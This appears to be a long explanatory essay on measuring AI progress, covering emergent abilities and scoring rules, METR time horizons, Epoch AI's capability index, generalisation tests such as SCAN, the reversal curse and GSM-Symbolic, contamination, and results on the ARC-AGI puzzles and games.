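| Accuracy per token | Average number of correct tokens | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8.0 of 10 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9.0 of 10 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 of 10 | 90% |

From the first row to the last, per-token accuracy rises by less than a quarter, while the exact-match score rises more than eightfold. A benchmark that gives no credit for partly correct answers can therefore make a gradual improvement look steep.

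Schaeffer and co-workers tested whether the sharp rise depends on the scoring rule, using OpenAI's models on multiplication and addition problems. When they counted how many tokens the model would have to change to reach the right answer, the rise became gradual. A larger set of test questions also showed that the smaller models scored slightly above zero, which a small test is likely to miss. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, over 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under either exact match or a rule that gave credit only if the model ranked the right option of a multiple-choice question first. The team also produced "emergent abilities" in ordinary image networks, where nobody had reported such jumps before, by choosing a harsh enough measure.

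The argument shows that a jump in a score is poor evidence of a jump inside the model, but exact match is still a suitable measure for some purposes. A sum with nine correct digits out of ten is wrong, and a program with one wrong token may not run. Users can therefore experience a sudden change in what a model is useful for even if its weights have not changed suddenly. The smooth measure is also of limited use for forecasting, because forecasters have to know in advance how accuracy per token will rise and how many tokens must be right at once.

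### Thresholds in loss and runs that split

Zhengxiao Du and co-workers offered evidence in 2024 that some jumps still appear when the metric is changed. They trained models of different sizes on the same text and compared them by loss instead of by number of weights. A small model trained for a long time and a larger one trained more briefly scored about the same if they had reached the same loss. On some tests, such as trivia, scores rose gradually from the start. On others, including MMLU and mathematical word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to rise.

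The same threshold appeared with measures that give credit for assigning a higher probability to the right option, which counts against the idea that scoring rules fully explain emergent abilities. But the figure of 2.2 applies only to models with the same tokenizer and training text, and the researchers identified it from finished results. The threshold explains why size alone predicts abilities poorly, but a developer would still have to find it for each new task.

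*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) suggests that chance can also cause jumps. Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many small transformers on addition and tested them on numbers longer than any they had seen in training. Some of the models differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. At many sizes, some runs learned a procedure that worked on longer numbers, others did badly, and few fell in between.

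Suppose 10% of training runs succeed at one model size, 50% at the next and 90% at the largest. The average rises steadily, but a developer who trains one model of each size may see failure, failure and success. Zhao and colleagues found some random seeds for which performance rose smoothly with size and others for which it jumped. Companies rarely train their largest models more than once, so a graph of their results usually shows only one seed at those sizes. On this account, the jump in an individual model is real, but its probability changes gradually with size.

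These were small networks on an artificial task, and it is unclear how many of the jumps in large models have this cause. The experiment still weakens emergence as an argument for a new paradigm, because small networks can also learn abruptly.

### METR's measure of task length

Scores on a single test run from 0 to 100%, so they can level off or jump for reasons that have little to do with general progress. To track the longer trend, researchers need a scale with no upper limit. The nonprofit METR introduced one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The scale measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time.

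To estimate it, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve, which one can write as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and s is the steepness of the curve. A model with a horizon of two hours and a steepness of 1 would succeed on 33% of four-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour ones. The horizon does not describe how long the model itself works, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results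 on the rest.

From GPT-2 in 2019 to early 2025, the best model's horizon doubled about every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task collection from 170 to 228 and estimated a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023, or about sevenfold growth a year. The old collection had given 165 days for the same period, so the estimate depends considerably on the choice of tasks. METR updated the measure again in November 2026 with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can handle tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year.

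This was faster than the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, had expected. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours, the top of which is a working week. By early March Cotra had written *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

Individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the collection then had few tasks that were hard enough. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move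 the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be distorted if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the others.

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 models. Difficulty rose steadily with task length, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easier range roughly between GPT-4 in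 2023 and the first reasoning models in late 2024. If Fithian is right, METR's measure probably exaggerates progress in that period, and the later acceleration is harder to dismiss.

### The break in 2024

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. It uses a method from the statistics of school exams to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so a model gets more credit for succeeding on a test that most models fail. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to the Globaia dashboard, and only the distances between models are meaningful.

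| Model | Release | Index | Points per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 122 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 1.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 1.6 |

The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 is above even the faster trend of recent years, but caution that it is a single data point.

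Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the change of pace was real. It used the index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, a combined score from several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the following six months. It then added a data point and repeated the test.

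On WeirdML, a single straight line worked best. On the other three measures, a pair of lines worked best, one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several steadily accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so it is unclear from these data whether the pace changed once or is still increasing.

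It is also hard to say which change in the models caused the acceleration, because within a few months developers began to use more reinforcement learning, to let models write out their reasoning and to use more computation for each answer. The dates of these changes match the acceleration only roughly. In a separate estimate, Epoch AI put the break in its index at April 2024, with progress 90% faster afterwards, and the break in METR's measure at October 2024, with progress 40% faster. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, between the two breaks.

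This is the clearest jump in capability on record, but it happened within the history of LLMs. METR's data begin with GPT-2 and Epoch AI's analysis begins in 2022, so neither can show whether LLMs jumped ahead of the recurrent networks they replaced. The break does suggest that how models are trained and used after pretraining can change the pace of progress, an effect that the scaling laws for pretraining loss do not describe.

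The acceleration may also be narrower than a general index implies. The three measures that show it consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measures would be. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, which also involves programming but allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed one.

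Inside companies, models seem to handle much shorter tasks than the benchmark trend suggests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections of METR's time horizons with data OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. At a success rate of 80%, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived these projections from Epoch AI's index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs, which depend on other people and on knowledge of earlier work. It also warns that models do worse when reviewers judge the whole result than when a program runs a fixed check.

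METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), includes tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

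## Generalisation beyond the training data

Scaling laws predict a model's loss on text from the same sources as its training data, but they reveal little about its performance on tasks that those sources don't contain. If François Chollet is right that even the largest models work only close to their training examples, that is evidence that they are an extension of earlier deep learning.

A model generalises when it gives correct answers for inputs outside its training set. The easier case is generalisation within the training distribution, where the new inputs come from the same source as the training data. For example, AlexNet's training and test photographs came from the same collection. Out-of-distribution generalisation means giving correct answers for inputs that differ systematically from the training data, such as pencil drawings for a network trained on photographs. Compositional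 generalisation means correctly handling new combinations of familiar parts. It is often unclear whether a question lies outside an LLM's training distribution, because the training text covers so much and most companies keep it secret.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

A common version of Chollet's criticism is that neural networks "only interpolate". For example, a model that predicts house prices from floor area alone, trained on homes of 50 to 200 square metres, interpolates when it prices a home of 120 square metres and extrapolates when it prices one of 400. When inputs have many measurements, a prediction usually counts as interpolation if the new input lies inside the convex hull of the training examples. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points.

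*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) showed that modern networks almost never interpolate by this definition. An input inside the hull must fall within the range of the training examples on every measurement. With 1,000 training examples, a new example from the same source has a 99.8% chance (1 − 2/1,001) of doing so on one measurement, but only about a 14% chance of doing so on all of 1,000 independent measurements. Even an example that does can lie outside the hull, because the hull also has a boundary in every diagonal direction.

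For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, interpolation becomes likely only when the number of training examples exceeds about

2^(d/2) / d

With 100 dimensions this is already 11 trillion examples, and a typical photograph for an image classifier consists of 150,528 numbers.

Balestriero and colleagues found that even data on a single curve can have a hull with many dimensions, if the curve bends in enough directions. The hull of real photographs can therefore have many dimensions even if the photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. The researchers also tested whether a network interpolates between its internal representations instead of between pixels. When they took 30 of the 512 numbers in a trained image network's internal representation, only about 1% of the test images from ImageNet, AlexNet's dataset, fell inside the hull of the training images.

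So an ordinary new photograph of a leopard and a photograph of a leopard-print sofa are both outside the hull. The network classifies the first correctly and the second incorrectly, and the definition can't explain the difference. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) likewise notes that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when training and test examples come from the same distribution. Critics presumably mean something looser, that networks succeed only on inputs that resemble the training data in the ways that matter for the task. This may be true, but testing it requires specifying those ways first. Researchers usually do so by withholding one kind of example from training and testing the model on it.

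### The SCAN test before and after LLMs

The best-known test of this type is SCAN. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, asked whether recurrent networks learn language as people do. Someone who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". SCAN has 20,910 commands in a tiny artificial language, which a network must translate into actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, repeated four times. Lake and Baroni tried 180 network designs, including LSTMs, and divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways.

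| Commands in the training set | Commands in the test set | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| a random 80% | the other 20% | 99.8% |
| all that need up to 22 actions | those that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "turn left" alone, and all commands with other verbs | combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "jump" alone, and all commands with other verbs | combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

The networks did well on "turn left" because the action of turning left also occurs in other commands, such as "walk left". The jump action occurred only with the one-word command "jump". Adding 8 combinations with "jump" to the training set raised accuracy on the remaining combinations to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. The networks generalised, but gradually and from similar examples. Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks could not extract systematic rules.

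Five years later, an LLM solved the test with longer commands almost perfectly. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou, Schärli and colleagues used OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, without changing its weights. Their prompts contained 8 examples of splitting a command into parts and 14 examples of translating short commands. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) describes how this works for "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model first splits the command into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It then translates these in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next. The model translated 99.7% of the test commands correctly and made 13 errors. In one, it repeated an action 9 times instead of 12.

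This comparison does not control for differences in architecture, network size or prior training. Lake and Baroni's networks started from random weights, so they had no prior information about what "twice" means, whereas the LLM had already been trained on ordinary English and program code. SCAN had also been public for more than four years and may have been in the LLM's training data.

The test changed too. According to *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020), about 80% of the commands in the length test contain a phrase such as "walk around left thrice". That phrase alone takes 24 actions, so it never occurs in the training set, and the test gave the recurrent networks an unseen pattern as well as longer sequences. Zhou and colleagues chose translation examples that covered everything a SCAN command can mean, and one of their splitting examples contains "look around right thrice".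 Their model also produced short formulas such as ("TURN_RIGHT" + "RUN") * 4 * 3, which a separate script expanded into the full list of actions.

The same paper includes a better-controlled comparison. When the researchers gave the same model the same 14 translation examples but did not have it split the commands, it scored 16.2%. Memory of SCAN therefore can't be the main reason it scored 99.7% with splitting. But the model combined the parts reliably only after people had shown it how to split the commands.

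The result shows that a pretrained network can learn to handle SCAN's longer commands from a prompt, which supports the claim that LLMs brought a new kind of use. It doesn't show that an LLM would extract rules from Lake and Baroni's training set better than an LSTM. An LLM wasn't necessary either, since specialised systems that combined neural networks with symbolic rules had already solved SCAN after training on the full set. Some researchers also doubt how much the test measures. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that success on SCAN does not necessarily require strong generalisation, and Lake and Baroni's follow-up with João Loula, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), found that recurrent networks generalise considerably when they only have to rearrange familiar words.

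### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that an LLM that has learned "A is B" often can't work out "B is A", a surprising failure for a system with so much knowledge. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity child from the parent's name only 33% of the time.

Famous children appear in more texts than their parents, so this difference could have other causes. The researchers therefore also trained models on facts about invented people. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) gives one of these facts as an example, "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When the prompt referred to the film's director, the model was no more likely to produce Daphne Barrington's name than a random one.

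The training objective is the likely reason for the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". When a sentence gives a name and then a description, next-token prediction adjusts the weights so that the name leads to the description, but nothing in the sentence trains the opposite direction. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a language model trained to fill in gaps, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Meta's Llama scored 0%. A different fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, had similar success by training on each text both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact. They also explain that more data alone doesn't solve the problem because most facts are rare, even in trillions of tokens, and may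 appear in only one order.

The reversal curse is thus a weakness of left-to-right prediction and not of neural networks in general. It also affects only facts stored in the weights, as models can usually reverse "A is B" when it is in the prompt. Human memory has a direction too, which is why the alphabet is hard to say backwards, but most people who had learned who directed a film would recognise the question when it was asked the other way round. Asking a 2026 model about Tom Cruise's mother would no longer be a good test, because the example is so well known that the web now contains it in both directions. A fair test would need newly invented facts and access to the model's training.

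### Common and rare versions of a task

A model that has learned a general procedure should be able to apply it under unusual assumptions. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Zhaofeng Wu and co-workers, tested this with "counterfactual" versions of familiar tasks. One was addition in base 9, where 14 + 27 is 42 instead of 41. The procedure is the same as in base 10, except that you carry at nine instead of ten. The study covered 11 tasks and, according to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), tested GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM 2.

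The models did substantially worse on the counterfactual versions, even when they wrote out their reasoning. Wu and co-workers also asked simple control questions to check that a model had understood the changed assumption. GPT-4 usually answered these correctly, so misunderstanding the instructions doesn't explain its errors. The models still did better than chance in most cases. They had learned something more general than a list of answers, though less general than the full procedure.

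*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, gives a reason to expect this pattern. A system trained to predict text should do better when the answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. One test used a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the cipher was the same.

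McCoy's group repeated the tests on the reasoning model o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). The model did far better than earlier ones on rare tasks, such as forming acronyms from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it was still more accurate when the answer was likely, and needed fewer tokens of reasoning to reach it. Training on reasoning had reduced the model's sensitivity to how common a task or answer was, but hadn't removed it. Models have improved greatly in the two years since, so we can't infer from these results how large the effect is now. The same is true of Wu's study, which tested even older models.

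Defenders of LLMs reply that people also reason worse about unfamiliar content. In a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966, people must decide which of four cards to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". About one in ten choose correctly. About three quarters do when a rule with the same logic concerns who may drink beer at what age. In 2022 Ishita Dasgupta and co-workers at DeepMind found that content affects language models' reasoning in similar ways.

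People also do worse on unfamiliar versions of a task, so a drop in performance doesn't prove that a system can't reason. The comparison gives less support to the claim that people and models fail for the same reason. Most adults who understand base 9 can add in it correctly if they work slowly, while GPT-4 still did worse on the unfamiliar version even when it wrote out its steps.

### GSM-Symbolic and irrelevant clauses

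The most widely cited evidence that LLMs only match patterns uses GSM8K, a collection of school word problems that require only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024), a study from Apple, turned 100 of these problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. It also tested versions with an added, irrelevant clause. In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

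| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion weights) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |

The drop in scores when names and numbers change is weak evidence against reasoning, because the strongest models lost little. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the 25 models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. The new versions also had larger numbers on average, making the arithmetic harder. After allowing for this, half of the remaining changes were no longer significant. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the same problems, o3 lost 2.2 points, GPT-5 lost 1.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 0.9. Across 14 models,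 the average loss rose from 2.4 to 8.3 points when Singh and colleagues also rewrote the story around the numbers. But their procedure favoured difficult rewrites, because it discarded many that three other models had all solved.

The irrelevant clauses lowered scores much more, and it is harder to say whether they still do. Apple did not release these problems, so later researchers had to write their own. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 945 problems with supposedly irrelevant clauses written by Opus 4.6. Across all 945, the results closely matched Apple's. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 passed. On those, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss. The post concludes that the models had reasonably guessed that the clauses mattered, since people seldom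 mention a number for no reason.

That explanation fits some of Apple's problems better than others. One asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each, and a reader might well leave out the donated ones. But the kiwi problem has only one sensible answer. The check may also have been partly circular, because an AI model is likely to call a clause ambiguous if that kind of clause misleads AI models. A second AI checker would have kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, although the loss was insignificant on that selection too.

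Qu and Gomes (2026) ran a stricter test in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. An AI model proposed three clauses for each template, and the researchers chose one by hand. With the chosen clauses, Llama 3.3's score (70 billion weights) fell from 95.0% to 78.0%. With a neutral clause containing the same number, the model scored 89.8%, so the clause's content mattered more than the extra number.

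They then looked for where in the network the error arises. They ran the model on a problem with a neutral clause, copied its internal representation of the problem, and inserted it into a run on the misleading version. Up to layer 22 of 80, this almost completely restored the right answer, but by layer 36 it had almost no effect. In other experiments, the model settled which operations to carry out between these layers. Doubling the output of 134 attention heads there corrected 51% of the wrong answers, compared with 19% for randomly chosen heads elsewhere. The model seems to have an orderly procedure for solving word problems that a misleading clause can disrupt.

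Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and stronger models seem less vulnerable. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested models on the 100 problems Apple's templates were based on, and found that irrelevant context caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini. The effect is easier to find in Bangla, which makes up a much smaller part of most training data than English. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), adding two misleading statements lowered the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%, and the reasoning models in *DAGGER* (2026) lost 14 to 20 points. One would expect this if robustness depends partly on how much similar text a model has learned from.

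Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that a pupil with real understanding would not be so sensitive to a change of names, but they did not test any pupils. Children make errors much like the one with the kiwis. In 1979 French researchers told 97 primary-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked for the captain's age. Seventy-six of them calculated an answer from the numbers.

### Contamination

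Many of these results are hard to interpret because test questions, or close copies of them, may be in a model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination. GSM8K has been public since 2021, and Singh and colleagues found clear signs that models had memorised parts of it. In some of their faulty rewrites, the numbers had changed by mistake, but models sometimes still gave the original answer, which was no longer correct.

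Contamination weakens evidence that models can reason, because a high score may come partly from memory. It also weakens evidence that they can't, because a lower score on new problems may only mean that memorised answers no longer help. A model that can solve 85% of a set of problems and has memorised the answers to another 10% will score 95% on the published problems and 85% on new versions of them. The first score is too high, but the model still solves 85% of problems it has never seen. Mirzadeh and colleagues themselves suggested contamination as a possible reason for the drop with new names and numbers. Contamination can't explain GPT-4o's fall from 94.9% to 63.1%, because both sets of problems had new numbers.

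Singh and colleagues also rewrote questions from three tests outside arithmetic. Accuracy fell by about 5% on a test from 2022, hardly at all on one from 2024, and not at all on one from November 2025. Contamination would produce this pattern, though the tests also differ in subject and difficulty.

Published criticism can become training data. A model that now ignores Oliver's small kiwis may have learned to recognise irrelevant information, or it may have learned from the many discussions of the kiwi example. Changing the numbers in a problem only partly helps, since a model can still reuse a memorised method. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) therefore includes problems that look almost the same as the originals but can't be solved in the same way. Test makers can also keep their questions secret, as the ARC designers do with some of their puzzles.

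## The ARC puzzles and learning unfamiliar tasks

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a test in which every puzzle has its own rule, so memorized answers and methods should help little. François Chollet published it in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs it. For five years ARC was a standard example of something deep learning could not do. By December 2026 the best systems had scored above 90% on its second version and 100% on its third, though the 100% score depends on the software around the model. Researchers disagree about what caused the improvement.

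### Intelligence as efficient learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The definition accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how much the test differs from that experience. If two systems start with the same knowledge and practise for the same time, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent by this definition.

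On this definition, a high score is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in rules. In Chollet's example, nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn, which a chess program may not have. Similarly, an LLM that passes a law exam after training on trillions of tokens has not shown that it can learn from as little material as a student who passes after a year of study.

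Chollet does not claim that this is the only valid definition, and he agrees that skill is the right thing to measure when the task itself is the goal. A hospital that needs accurate X-ray readings, for example, has little reason to care how efficiently the system learned to produce them. But the definition matters for the dispute over LLMs because it distinguishes the ability to do many things from the ability to learn new ones.

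### A grid puzzle

An ARC puzzle has about three example pairs of coloured grids on average. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new input grid and has to draw the output grid with every cell correct.

In one of Chollet's puzzles, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. In the first pair of a simplified version, the input has a red square in column 2 and a blue square in column 8 of the same row, and the output has the red square in column 7. Both "move red five cells to the right" and "move red until it touches blue" fit this pair. In the second pair, the red square starts in row 1, the blue one is in row 5 of the same column, and the red square ends up in row 4. Only the rule about touching fits both pairs. If the test grid then has an L-shaped red object to the right of a blue one, the solver should slide the whole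 L left until it touches the blue object.

To do this, the solver has to treat neighbouring red cells as one object. ARC is designed for solvers that already have a few such concepts, including objects, small numbers, simple geometry and goals, which developmental psychologists think people are born with. The puzzles avoid language and learned symbols such as arrows, so that prior study gives neither people nor machines much of an advantage.

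Chollet wrote in 2019 that no existing machine-learning technique, deep learning included, seemed able to approach ARC, and suggested a system that searches for short programs that fit the examples. He also acknowledged that the test's 1,000 puzzles might share enough concepts to allow shortcuts, and that nobody had shown that success on ARC predicts success at anything else.

The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but usually combines several rules in one puzzle. People need about 30 seconds for a typical puzzle from the first set and about 300 for one from the second.

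### A game without instructions

The third version replaced the puzzles with small video games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games, 25 of them public. At each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and chooses one of up to seven actions. The player gets no explanation of what the actions do, what the shapes represent or how to win. The game changes only when the player acts, so speed doesn't matter.

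In a public game called LS20, the player carries a symbol that has to match a target when the player reaches the goal. A new player might press each key once, see which cells change and work out which shape they control. Touching one kind of marker rotates the symbol, and in a later level another kind changes its colour. Moves use up energy, which the player can restore at refuelling stations. Each station works only once, which players learn by returning to an empty one or noticing that it has changed. By level 5 the rotation marker moves, so the player has to time the contact and still reach the goal before the energy runs out. Someone pressing keys at random would win the first level about once in 355 attempts, and later levels almost never.

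The score measures how few actions a player needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. For each completed level it is

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the player took and h is the number taken by roughly the median person who finished that level. A player who needs 20 actions where people need 10 scores 25%, and one who needs 100 scores 1%. A cap limits the reward for beating people, and later levels count more. In a game with five levels, a player who matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. Thinking, taking notes and running code outside the game all count as zero actions.

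A score of 100% is better than a typical person's, since many people fail some levels. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

### From near zero to 100%

Larger pretrained models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1 for years. GPT-3 scored 0%, and GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored about 5%. A program with no language model had already reached about 20% in a 2020 competition by trying combinations of hand-written operations.

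In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained this version on most of the public practice puzzles. The version it later released scored 41% to 53% at lower reasoning settings, and in May 2025 Chollet and co-workers reported that it scored only 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

The same thing happened with the games. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Scores then rose much faster than they had on the first version. The last two columns below give scores under two different harnesses:

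| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize also runs competitions in which entrants must work with limited hardware and no internet connection, which rules out the largest commercial models. The winner in 2025 scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the results announced on 4 December 2026, and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. The best competition entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%, and its $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

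### What the harness supplies

A model has to give hundreds of separate replies to play one of these games, and the harness determines how much of its earlier work the model can still use. After ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. ARC Prize attributed the failures to faults in the models' reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

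OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble to the harness. Sol writes private reasoning before each action, and OpenAI had trained it to continue from that reasoning, but the official harness deleted it after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

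ARC Prize has since reported results for both arrangements. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, for about $26,000, and 99.9% in the adapter, for about $19,000. The adapter run cost less because a model that plays well needs fewer moves. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% in the standard harness and 97.5% in an adapter.

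The standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats every company's model alike. For testing whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, the adapter seems fairer to methodical players of any kind, since people also remember what they were thinking one move ago, and the adapter contains no advice about the games. The widely repeated comparison sets Astra's 99.9% with the adapter against Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness. In the standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, which is still a very large gain that memory settings can't explain.

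Other harnesses do contain advice. In an early experiment for ARC Prize, researchers built harnesses while looking at three public games. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but its score on a different game stayed at 0%. ARC Prize therefore keeps results on the public games off its official leaderboard. It also released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

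This makes some results hard to interpret. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised Claude Fable 5's score from 58.7% in an ordinary coding harness to 99.2% on the public games, without changing the model's weights. Their experiments also show which parts of the harness helped, which is more informative than the 99.2% score.

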